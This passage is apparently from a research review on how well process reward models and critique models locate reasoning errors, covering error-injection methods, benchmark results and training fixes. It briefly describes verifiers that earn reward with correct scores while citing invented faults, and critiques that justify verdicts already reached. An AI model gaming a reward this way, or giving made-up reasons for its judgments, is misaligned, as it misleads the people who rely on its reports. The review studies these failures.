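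The difference in a verifier's score within each pair is more informative than the number of pairs in which it judges both copies correctly, because the difference shows how the verifier responded to the change. Counting pairs may add little to the verifier's ordinary accuracy. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found this with hate-speech classifiers. On one set of pairs, DeepSeek correctly classified 95.5% of one kind of text and 92.0% of the other. If its mistakes were unrelated, it would get both right in 87.9% of pairs, and the actual figure was 87.7%.

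### How to build an error twin

The most exact procedure comes from Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*. They work with logic problems, in which a program can check every step. If the correct chain is $s_1^+, \ldots, s_T^+$ and the error goes in at step $k$, the wrong chain must meet three conditions:

- Every step before $k$ is the same as in the correct chain.
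- Step $k$ does not follow from the starting facts and the steps before it.
- Every later step follows from the altered step $k$.

The builder first chooses $k$. They should spread the errors over many positions, because a verifier can otherwise score well by guessing. In ProcessBench's natural errors, a rule based on position alone was right about a quarter of the time. The test set also needs unaltered solutions of the same lengths, or the number of steps may show which solutions contain an error.

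Next, the builder injects an error that suits the step. In one of Chi and Wang's examples, a rule states that exactly one of two statements is true, and earlier steps have shown that the first is false. The correct chain concludes that the second is true, while the wrong chain treats the rule as if the statements had to be both true or both false, and so concludes that the second is false.

The change should also be small. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an edit may change only one claim and at most 20% of the step's tokens. In a short step, even a one-word edit can exceed that limit. Changing one word in "That leaves 84 pens" changes a quarter of the step.

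The builder then has to confirm that the altered step is wrong. If a solution has established that $x^2 = 9$, changing "$x = 3$ is a solution" to "$x = -3$ is a solution" produces another true step. Without this check, a good verifier would be marked wrong for accepting it. Chi and Wang's program discards any altered conclusion that still follows from the earlier steps. Some errors need a different test because their conclusions are true, as when a solution uses a fact before establishing it. To catch these, the program also checks the order in which steps depend on each other.

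Recomputing the later steps leaves only one mistake and prevents a later contradiction from exposing it. It can also make the two chains differ in length. In one pair that Chi and Wang print, the wrong chain skips a necessary step and still reaches the right conclusion. It has six steps and the correct chain has seven, so a verifier could tell them apart by counting steps.

A simple text-only classifier, which reads the altered step without the question or the earlier steps, can find less obvious giveaways. Nobody can tell from "That leaves 84 pens" alone whether the step is wrong. If the classifier beats chance on such steps, the wrong steps must have something else in common, such as greater length or a phrase that the model writing the errors tends to use.

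Blind human review catches problems the classifier misses. Reviewers read altered and unaltered solutions in a mixed order, without knowing which are which, and mark the errors they find. If they find a second mistake, or disagree that the intended one is a mistake, the builder drops the pair. Reviewers can also flag solutions that look artificial. Shukla and colleagues add that reviewers should approve each edit before anyone sees how the tested model responds to it. Otherwise, the team might keep the pairs that give the result it hoped for.

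### Whether injected errors resemble natural ones

Researchers inject errors because natural ones are hard to control. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a team needed the same solutions in several formats with one known error in each, so they made 42 faulty solutions and checked each by hand. However, a verifier may recognize planted errors and miss the ones that models really make, or the reverse. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of benchmarks for detecting false statements by AI, warns that results on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gives a similar warning about errors injected into research papers.

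The direct comparisons come from neighbouring fields, and their results are mixed. *DataTrace* (2026) tests AI agents that look for the cause of faults in data pipelines, and compares 258 injected faults with 10 real incidents. The two sets shared no fault types. GPT-5 found the cause in 43% of the injected cases and 70% of the runs on real incidents, but the three models tested ranked in the same order on both sets. With ten incidents and three models, this is weak evidence that injected faults preserve rankings and fairly good evidence that they do not predict success rates.

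*Aegis* (2025) provides more favorable evidence that injected errors resemble real ones. It compares 9,533 agent records containing injected errors with two collections of real failures, using a model that represents each record as a point in space. The injected set was 0.521 away from one of the real sets, and the two real sets were 0.490 apart. However, each point represents a whole record and may mostly reflect its subject and format, so similar distances do not show that the errors are alike.

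Injected errors can closely match natural ones if the task is narrow enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers collected 100 multiplication errors made by a model and drew 10,000 artificial errors for each. Nearly all the natural errors appeared at least once among the artificial ones, but training on the artificial errors did not teach models to correct their own.

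The objection matters less when twins are used only to test whether a verifier responds to the question. If its score falls when only the question changes, it is responding to the question, even if no model would have made that mistake. But the size of the fall is weak evidence of how many natural errors the verifier will catch. One way to avoid this problem is to repair the first error in a natural wrong solution, so that the error in the pair is real.

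### PRMBench: results by type of error

PRMBench, by Song and colleagues, is the largest test of PRMs on injected errors, with 6,216 solutions and 83,456 step labels. The altered solutions average about 13 steps, and the first error comes on average at step 7.8. GPT-4o wrote the errors, and no program checked them. Five volunteers, who knew the solutions had been altered, reviewed a tenth of the collection and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

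The main score, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the wrong steps and one for recognizing the correct ones. About 16% of the steps are wrong, so a verifier that approved everything would score 0 on the first and about 91 on the second, for a PRMScore of about 46. Scores near that level show no ability to find errors:

| Verifier | False statement | Contradicts another step | Rule from the wrong domain | Missing condition | Subtly altered statement |
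|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 84.8 | 85.0 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 71.8 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 57.6 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 73.7 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 60.3 | 71.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 49.4 | 44.5 | 41.3 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, prompted | 55.5 | 71.6 | 58.1 | 47.4 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 72.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 65.7 |

A verifier that only compares steps with each other should do best on contradictions. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a general mathematics model, fits this pattern well, scoring 71.6 on contradictions and 55.5 on ordinary false statements. The PRMs do not fit it. They average 58.1 on contradictions and 61.5 on false statements, so a simple consistency check cannot explain their results. The comparison is imperfect because a false statement may also contradict another step.

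Missing conditions are the hardest of these errors for both Qwen PRMs and GPT-4o to detect, though not for people. A solution that divides by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$ contains no false number or odd phrase, so a verifier has to detect that the condition is missing.

Most PRMs are also lenient, which the single score doesn't show. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps but caught only 31% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 83% and caught 58%. The PRM's 31% is low partly because it flagged only 3.5% of the redundant steps, many of which are true.

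Results on ordinary false statements give some evidence about whether injected errors are realistic. On PRMBench's false statements, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM flagged the first error in 56% of solutions and the 72-billion-parameter version in 67%. On the three harder subsets of ProcessBench, where the errors are natural, they located about 59% and 69%. PRMBench appears to use the easier standard, giving credit even if the verifier has already flagged a correct step. Math-Shepherd, for example, flags nearly half of all correct steps and still gets credit for 55% of first errors. So GPT-4o's false statements do not seem easier to locate than natural errors, although the solutions containing them are also longer.

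The PRMs Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B caught more errors late in a solution than early in it, while the prompted commercial models were about equally accurate throughout. Rollout labels would produce this pattern in Math-Shepherd, because a model has more chance to recover from an early mistake.

A solution that Song and colleagues print shows why the construction checks are necessary. The problem asks for a product that reduces to squared sines. GPT-4o's altered version introduces the formula for a sum of sines, and steps 8 to 13 all count as wrong. But the formula in step 9 is a valid identity, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The first false calculation is in step 12, which replaces the sine of 45° with 1. A verifier that accepts steps 9 to 11 is therefore penalized for a defensible verdict. The last step also includes a remark that "the mistake didn't change the value" of the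 answer, which reveals that the solution contains an error.

PRMBench scores are a poor guide to which PRM is best at choosing answers. Across 13 PRMs, PRMScores ranged from 47.0 to 68.2, while accuracy in choosing among eight solutions stayed between 82.6% and 84.4%. Math-Shepherd, which had the lowest PRMScore, was slightly more accurate at choosing solutions than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM.

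The best model in the original test, an early version of Gemini 2.0 with reasoning, scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people. Newer models have done better on *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical benchmark with the same scoring, where GPT-5.4 scored 75.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7. A PRM built for medicine scored 56.1, even though it caught 84% of the wrong steps, because it also flagged many correct ones.

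### Locating errors in logic chains

Chi and Wang's pairs meet a stricter standard than PRMBench, since a program verifies each one. They tested five general models on 100 chains of 7 to 10 steps and measured how often each model judged a step correctly and how often it identified the first error. The last column is a calculation from their step accuracies:

| Model | Steps judged correctly | First error identified | Expected if mistakes were independent |
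|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% | 5% |

From the gap between the first two columns, Chi and Wang conclude that localization is more than ordinary step classification. A gap would appear even if it were not. To identify an error at step $k$, a model has to accept the $k-1$ steps before it and reject step $k$. If it judges each step correctly with probability $a$, and its mistakes are independent, it succeeds with probability

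$$a^k$$

The last column assumes that the error is at step 4. Its values for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 are close to what they achieved, so the gap is not evidence of a separate weakness in finding where an error begins. The formula does imply that localization is harder in long solutions. At Gemini's step accuracy, the chance of identifying an error at step 10 would be only 54%.

They also used 20,000 examples to train PRMs to choose among eight answers to each logic problem. Using these PRMs instead of the untrained models as selectors raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. The gains over the best alternative PRMs were smaller, at 1.6 and 0.5 points.

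Whether the Llama PRM beat majority voting is unclear. Chi and Wang report an average of 57.4% for voting, but the seven scores they list average 60.9%, which would put voting ahead. Either the average or one of the scores must be wrong.

Training on logic helped only a little with mathematics. Llama's F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 10.0 after 5,000 examples and to 19.2 after 20,000. A model that always judged correctly whether a solution contained an error, but guessed where the error was, would score more than twice as high, so the improvement is not evidence that Llama learned to locate mathematical errors.

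### The same text under a different question

The strictest published test of this kind uses question twins, which change the problem but keep the solution step the same. *Outcome Is Not Verification*, an anonymous submission to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, applies this test to structured arithmetic and logic problems. A typical step is "u2 = u1 + x2 = 10", where the problem gives the value of x2. Changing that value makes the same step false. The team also checked that neither a step's text alone nor its position predicted its label.

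They trained simple linear scorers on the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as it read each step, rather than testing finished PRMs. They trained one scorer on labels for whether the whole solution ended with the right answer, and another on labels for whether the individual step was valid. Everything else was the same, so differences between the scorers come from the labels.

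The main measure, flip accuracy, is the share of same-text pairs in which the valid copy scores higher:

$$\text{FlipAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[s(\text{valid}_i) > s(\text{invalid}_i)\right]$$

Guessing would give 0.5. A scorer that looked only at the words in the step could do no better, since they are identical.

| Measure | Arithmetic, outcome labels | Arithmetic, step labels | Logic, outcome labels | Logic, step labels |
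|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip accuracy | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Separation of valid and invalid steps, with the outcome held fixed | 0.679 | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.975 |
| First error located | 0.669 | 0.626 | 0.831 | 0.961 |
| First error located, unfamiliar wording | 0.671 | 0.438 | 0.753 | 0.883 |

All four flip accuracies are far above 0.5, so these scorers respond to more than the surface of the step. The scorers trained on outcome labels do almost as well as those trained on step labels, but flip accuracy gives them an advantage. When the changed number affects the answer, the solution with the invalid step ends in a wrong answer, so a scorer can rank the pair correctly just by predicting which solution will fail.

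The second row removes that advantage by comparing valid and invalid steps separately within solutions with right final answers and solutions with wrong ones, then averaging the two results. Some solutions have invalid steps but a right answer because the error is in a side calculation that the answer never uses. On this measure, where 0.5 is again chance, outcome labels do much worse than step labels in logic and somewhat worse in arithmetic. A scorer can therefore be sensitive to the question and still mainly predict whether the final answer is right.

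In the third row, the scorer with outcome labels gets the higher score for locating arithmetic errors, 0.669 against 0.626. For each pair of problems, the team stored three solutions, two of which contain no error. If the score covers all three, a scorer that never flagged anything would get 0.667. The scorer with outcome labels is almost exactly at that level, both overall and on unfamiliar wording, so its result is no evidence that it can locate errors.

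The arithmetic scorer with step labels has a different problem. A third of the test solutions use a wording that never appeared in training. The scorer gets 0.626 overall and 0.438 on the new wording, which implies about 0.72 on the familiar wordings. That is better than never flagging a step, but its score on the new wording is much worse than never flagging one. Its flip accuracy on the new wording is still 0.817, so it usually ranks the valid copy above the invalid one. The new wording seems to shift its scores relative to the fixed cutoff for calling a step wrong. Same-text pairs cannot detect this effect of surface features, because both copies in a pair share the wording.

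These results come from one training run at full scale, with simple scorers and a small model, so they may not hold for released PRMs. The same method does work with larger tasks. In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to marking school science answers. They left the student's answer alone and edited the mark scheme, so they knew exactly how much the mark should change. When they shifted the boundaries between mark bands, an untrained Qwen3-8B grader had an average error of 9% of the required change. When they rescaled the total number of points, its error was 73%, and the best of their trained graders still had an error of 50%.

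## Whether a written critique shows that the error was found

A PRM gives only a score, but a critique model gives a reason for its verdict, which a reader can check. If the critique corrects a step by writing "96 minus 15 is 81", the reader can do the subtraction to confirm that the step is wrong. But that error may not have caused the verdict, because a model can reach a verdict in some other way and write a suitable reason afterwards.

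### Four kinds of critique

When a critique model reports a fault in the pens problem, the result is one of four kinds. The first three critiques below are of the wrong chain (96, 84, 28) and the last is of the correct one (96, 81, 27):

| Kind | Critique | Verdict on the solution | Step named | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fault | "Step 2 is wrong, because 96 minus 15 is 81." | Right | Right | Right |
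| Wrong reason | "Step 2 is wrong, because the shop should divide before subtracting." | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Wrong step | "Step 3 is wrong, because 84 divided by 3 is 27." | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Invented fault | "Step 2 is wrong, because 96 minus 15 is 79." | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

A test of the overall verdict gives full credit to every critique of the wrong chain. ProcessBench gives no credit for naming step 3, but it gives equal credit to the two critiques that name step 2, even though only one correctly explains the error. Two critique models could therefore have the same ProcessBench score even if one explained nearly every error correctly and the other flagged steps that looked odd and gave invented reasons.

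In long documents, a correct location is even weaker evidence that a critique identified the actual error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes *ArxivMathGradingBench*, a test that uses errors in mathematics papers. The test's main scoring rule accepts any location inside the theorem that contains the known error, so a critique could be counted as correct even if it objects to something else in that theorem.

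### From the verdict to the step

In 2023, language models were poor even at identifying the step where a solution first went wrong. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) built BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of 2,186 solutions by the language model PaLM 2 to five kinds of task, such as sorting words and multistep arithmetic. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the first mistake in four of the tasks, and a program labelled most of the fifth. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time.

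The same models could often repair a mistake when given its location. Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2 replace the faulty step with a different one and continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when PaLM 2 restarted from a random step. The researchers concluded that finding mistakes was the bottleneck. However, PaLM 2 was not told what was wrong with the step and did not have to explain it, so the experiment shows that the location is useful but not that the model understood the mistake.

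Newer models locate these mistakes much better. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the test in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, and OpenAI's o3 scored 64% on word sorting and between 83% and 92% on the other four tasks.

On harder material, there is still a large gap between rejecting a wrong solution and naming the right step. In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had models mark every step of solutions to Olympiad-level problems. They published averages of the accuracies on right and wrong solutions, from which it is possible to recover the separate figures:

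| Verifier | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | First error named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 80% | 51% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected nine in ten wrong solutions but located the first error incorrectly in about two-fifths of them. In some of these cases, the model may have objected to an earlier step that the experts considered rigorous enough.

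Accuracy also depends on how the model is asked. When Pandit and colleagues asked Gemini directly for the first error instead of having it mark every step, the average of its two accuracies fell from 66.1% to 52.5%. They suspect that marking each step makes a model inspect the solution more closely. The effect was mixed for weaker models.

Wu and colleagues trained a critique model, OPV, to locate the error as well as judge whether the solution is correct. It is designed for long chains of thought, which contain false starts and repeated calculations. Another model first condenses the chain to the steps that lead to the answer, and OPV looks for the first error in this summary. The summary is easier for both models and human annotators to check, but OPV can't find an error that the other model omitted or corrected when summarizing.

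On OPV-Bench, OPV gave the right overall verdict on 83.1% of solutions and exactly the right location on 71.9%. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 75.6% and 57.9%. Both measures include correct solutions, which have no error to locate, so the gap between verdict and location accuracy is wider on incorrect solutions.

OPV's training did not reward good reasons. If the true location is $\ell^*$ and the model names $\hat\ell$, its reward in the final stage of training is

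$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the verdict on the solution is wrong} \\ \lambda^{|\hat\ell - \ell^*|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, a critique of the wrong pens chain that named step 3 would earn 0.5, and one that named step 2 would earn 1 whatever explanation it gave. Experts had written down why each step was wrong, but the reward does not use their explanations. Wu and colleagues also chose the example critiques for an earlier stage of training by whether they named the right step.

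### Reasoning before the verdict

Writing out a check before giving a verdict does not always help. On BIG-Bench Mistake, GPT-4 scored 52.9% when it answered yes or no for each step and 43.4% when it first reasoned about each one. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 65% to 91% on tracking shuffled objects but lowered it from 68% to 10% on logical deduction. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each additional piece of generated text gives the model another chance to report a mistake that isn't there.

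Reasoning works better in models trained for it. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of verifier built from the same language model. An ordinary PRM learned to score steps from all 712,000 training labels in PRM800K. The other, ThinkPRM, writes out a check of each step before marking it, and learned from 1,000 written checks covering about 8,000 labels. ThinkPRM did better on the two hardest subsets of ProcessBench. When it rechecked its own checks on 200 solutions to Omni-MATH problems, it beat the ordinary PRM by 15 F1 points.

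Before this training, the underlying reasoning models were unreliable critics. Changing a few words in the instructions could shift F1 by three or four points. Some outputs never reached a verdict because the model started solving the problem from scratch or repeated itself until it hit the output limit. Accurate checks were usually under 3,000 tokens long, while inaccurate ones were especially common at 7,000 to 8,000. The smallest model gained more than 70 points from training on the 1,000 examples, probably in large part because it learned to finish in the right format.

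Khalifa and colleagues also compared two rules for selecting written checks to train on. The stricter rule kept a check only if its marks matched the human label for every step. The looser rule required only that the mark for the last step agree with whether the final answer was right, so it let through checks that named the wrong step. It gave 128,000 examples instead of 65,000, but the verifier trained on them was much worse at guiding a search. Matching every label removes the checks that name the wrong step, but a check with the right marks and a false explanation still passes, and Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious checks may remain.

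Because ThinkPRM writes its checks one after another, marking one step as wrong makes it more likely to mark later steps as wrong. This doesn't harm localization if the first mark was correct, but if it was mistaken, the later criticism may look like independent support for it.

### Whether the reported faults are real

The most direct evidence that verdict accuracy hides bad reasons comes from Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. If the experts' score was $s$ and the verifier's was $s'$, the reward was

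$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The verifier could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if the problems it listed did not exist.

To prevent this, the team had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model on the ratings. This meta-verifier judges whether each reported problem exists and whether the problems justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented problems earned little reward. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same.

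A test of verdicts alone would have found no difference between the two versions. It is less certain how much the reasons improved, because the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the final ratings. The verifier may have learned to give reasons that the meta-verifier rates highly but mathematicians would not accept.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) graded models' reasons against human ones. The models chose the better of two responses, a looser task than checking steps. In one example, the responses were advertisements limited to 100 characters, and both o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the one that people preferred. o3 counted the characters and noted that the other response left out the product's name. o3-mini praised the emoji and relied on the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. o3's reasons matched three of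 the four points on the human list, while o3-mini's matched none.

Over the whole benchmark, the two models chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the human ones only about half as well. The best of the 19 models recovered about 40% of the human reasons. This score measures how many of the human reasons a model covers, so a low score does not show that the model's other reasons are false. A model limited to five reasons may raise valid points that people did not list.

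Training on the verdict alone made the reasons worse. One model recovered 21% of the human reasons, down from 25%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward required both a good verdict and good reasons, the model recovered 37%. Judgments of taste leave more room for vague reasons than arithmetic does, but training verifiers only on scores or step numbers doesn't reward good reasons either.

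Strong and weak critique models tend to fail in different ways. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. A weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, accepted 251 invalid proofs and rejected only 17 valid ones. All but one of GPT-5.5's false rejections came from excessive strictness. A complaint that a proof skips a routine detail, for instance, can be accurate without justifying rejection, so an accurate remark about a step is not always evidence that the model has found an error.

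A critique model can also excuse an error with a false claim about the proof. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a student's proof that applies a theorem about matchings to an incorrectly defined graph. One critique gave the proof no points because the theorem is meaningless for that graph. Another gave it six points on the grounds that the student had implicitly corrected the definition partway through. Nothing in the proof supports that claim, as a reader can check.

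Formal logic makes these failures easier to detect because a program can check whether each inference in a proof is valid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on writing, checking and repairing such proofs. Some explanations contradicted themselves, and some outputs reversed their verdict partway through. Models also used inferences in their own proofs that they rejected when shown them in isolation. A model may therefore be able to recognize a fault but still miss it in a longer proof.

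### Strictness as an internal setting

A critique model that accepts a wrong step may be unable to detect the error, or it may be too lenient. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found evidence of leniency in Qwen3-8B's critiques of ProcessBench solutions. When the model accepted a wrong step, it tended to repeat the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. It also tended to present matters of style as reasoning errors when it rejected correct steps. The researchers suspected that the model was already inclined to accept or reject a step before it wrote the paragraph about it.

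To test this, they gave the model the same wrong solution 16 times and kept the solutions on which it sometimes found the error and sometimes passed every step. They recorded its internal activity at the blank line just before the paragraph on the wrong step. The difference between the average activity before a correct rejection, $\bar h_{\text{TR}}$, and before a false acceptance, $\bar h_{\text{FA}}$, gives a direction for strictness:

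$$d_{\text{strict}} = \bar h_{\text{TR}} - \bar h_{\text{FA}}$$

They then added a multiple of this direction at every blank line while the model checked new solutions. On the MATH subset of ProcessBench, the model passed 33.3% fewer wrong solutions at the best setting. Adding a corresponding direction for leniency, taken from correct solutions, reduced false alarms by 56.5%. The effect was concentrated around layer 22 of the model's 36 layers.

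The written reasons changed along with the verdicts. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, and the model accepted it. With the strictness direction added, the model calculated that the result should be x + 59, so it was already capable of finding the error when it accepted the solution.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the original critiques mainly justified verdicts the model had already reached. That is plausible for the failures they examined, but the steering direction may instead control how carefully the model checks, in which case the new calculation changed the verdict. Even an early verdict can be well founded, since the model has already read the whole solution and may have noticed the error while reading, as a PRM must.

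However, extra care can't be the whole explanation, because applying the strictness direction to every solution also made the model reject many more correct ones. Steering in this direction can therefore produce a complaint where there is no error. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem with VerifySteer, which first predicts from the model's internal activity whether the solution is right, then decides whether to steer the model and which way.

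With VerifySteer, FARE-20B, a model already trained as a verifier, located 37.3% of the errors in Hard2Verify, up from 28.5%. It also accepted more of the correct solutions, 81.0% compared with 76.2%. It still failed to locate more than three-fifths of the errors, so leniency explains only part of its difficulty with these proofs.

Simpler remedies helped less. Prompting Qwen3-8B to be more critical raised the share of Hard2Verify errors it located from 12.8% to 18.0%, but it also cut the share of correct solutions it accepted from 94.0% to 78.6%. A majority vote over eight critiques then restored most of the lost acceptances by removing random mistakes, but it located hardly any more errors (18.8%) because it couldn't remove leniency that all eight critiques shared.

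### Tone, length and authorship

The critiques that treated style as an error show that wording can affect a verdict, but not how often it does. In the earlier tests, confidence markers and persuasive sentences had only small effects on prompted judges. Those judges graded whole solutions, so the tests do not show whether a confident tone makes a critique model miss the step with the error.

Von Recum and colleagues interrupted reasoning models partway through a correct chain of thought, had another model paraphrase the text so far, and let the original models continue. They became less accurate and used fewer phrases that express doubt, such as "let me check". The content was the same, so the change of style seems to have made the models check their own reasoning less. The effect may be different when a model critiques someone else's solution, because it isn't continuing the paraphrased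 text as its own.

Pandit and colleagues compared results by which model had written the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, which could reflect a preference for its own style. But both Gemini and GPT-5 were worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to see. Because the solutions differed in content as well as author, a controlled test would be to show a critique model the same solution under different authors' names. A second test would be to rewrite one model's solution in another's style while keeping every error.

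### What drove the verdict

A critique may identify a real error that didn't cause the verdict. Suppose a critique model rejects the incorrect pens chain because its answer, 28, differs from the model's predicted answer, 27. The model then searches the steps for an error and outputs, "Step 2 is wrong, because 96 minus 15 is 81." The critique is correct, but the model might have accepted the same mistake in a chain that ended at 27.

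A tester can check whether the model's verdict on step 2 depended on the final answer by giving it a twin of the solution, identical except that the last number is changed to 27. If the model now accepts step 2, its verdict depended on the answer. The tester can also check for a false reason by repairing the supposed fault. If the model's complaint is that step 2 does not show its working, the tester can add "96 − 15 = 84" and see whether the model drops the complaint or replaces it with another.

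A third test is to edit the critique instead of the solution. The tester stops the model before its verdict, changes "96 minus 15 is 81" to "96 minus 15 is 84", and lets it continue. If the model still rejects the step, the written calculation was not necessary for the verdict. The tester has to read the rest of the critique, though, because the model might correct the edit.

The evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning and its verdict influence each other. ThinkPRM's advantage over a PRM built from the same model, and its further gains from rechecking, are hard to explain if the written reasoning has no effect on the verdict. The reversals that Arkoudas and Batzoglou found also suggest that a model can change its verdict as it writes. But Zhou and colleagues could change verdicts by intervening before the model wrote the relevant paragraph. And when Wang and colleagues rewarded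 a model only for its reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted them. A stated reason is therefore weak evidence of what caused a verdict, especially in a short critique from a model trained only on verdicts.

A reader can check whether the fault is real without knowing what led the model to flag it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts a critique as valid only if it includes a witness, such as a counterexample or an internal contradiction, that a checker can confirm within a fixed budget. In the pens problem, the witness is that 84 plus the 15 pens sold makes 99, but the shop had only 96. This confirms the error even if the model first suspected it because of the answer. A critique that passes every step has no comparable witness, so missed errors are much harder to detect.

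## Whether better training removes the weakness

A verifier may accept a wrong step because its training labels or objective were poor, which developers can fix. The weakness may instead come from learning from examples, since a verifier can learn any cue that happens to separate correct steps from wrong ones in its data. In that case, each repair would fix the mistakes developers had in mind and leave others.

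Four recent methods are relevant to this dispute. They change the training objective, the wrong steps in the training data, the labels, and the link between step scores and the final answer. Each might help a verifier find the first error more often, choose better solutions or ignore style, but improving one of these doesn't necessarily improve the others.

### Comparing steps instead of grading them

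Agrawal and colleagues blame false acceptances on the surplus of correct steps in PRM800K. Ordinary training grades each step separately. Their method, PRISM (unrelated to the answer-first verifier of the same name), trains on pairs instead. Each pair has the same question and the same earlier steps, followed by one good next step and one bad one. If the PRM scores them $r^+$ and $r^-$, the loss is

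$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as the gap grows. Every pair contains one step of each kind, so the surplus disappears.

PRM800K yields only about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the team took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong next steps. In the pens problem, the right step after "8 boxes of 12 pens make 96 pens" is "That leaves 81 pens." The wrong one could be "81 divided by 3 is 27", which is true but uses a number that the solution has not yet derived. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs. The team then dropped the pairs in which the wrong step outscored the right one, because such pairs make training unstable, so some of the worst false acceptances were never used in training. It introduced the remaining pairs from easy to hard.

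They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and tested it on PRMBench, the benchmark of injected errors:

| Further training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Ordinary loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

The extra data did little under the ordinary loss, so the objective clearly matters. But a PRM can also accept fewer wrong steps simply by becoming stricter. A rough check is to assume that the scores of correct and wrong steps follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves is then

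$$d = z(\text{share of correct steps accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong steps accepted})$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations. The distance is 1.72 − 0.51 = 1.21 before PRISM and 1.14 + 0.07 = 1.21 after it. On this assumption, raising the cutoff on the original PRM would have had the same effect. Real PRM scores need not follow bell curves, and Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM had the better trade-off across a range of cutoffs, so some of the gain on PRMBench is probably real.

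Training brought no such gain on the natural errors in ProcessBench. Averaged over its four subsets, the share of errors located rose from 61.9% to 65.6% by the third stage of training, while the share of correct solutions accepted fell from 89.1% to 80.3%. The average F1 fell from 73.0 to 72.3. Agrawal and colleagues say these results follow the same pattern as those on PRMBench. The verifier did become stricter on both benchmarks, but its overall score improved only on PRMBench.

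The gains on PRMBench also reflect the training data. The largest gain, from 55.0 to 66.0, was on circular reasoning, in which a solution relies on something it has not yet established. This error closely resembles the later steps that PRISM used as bad examples. Scores hardly changed for steps that contradict earlier ones (67.4 to 67.5) and fell for confidently worded errors (78.5 to 75.6).

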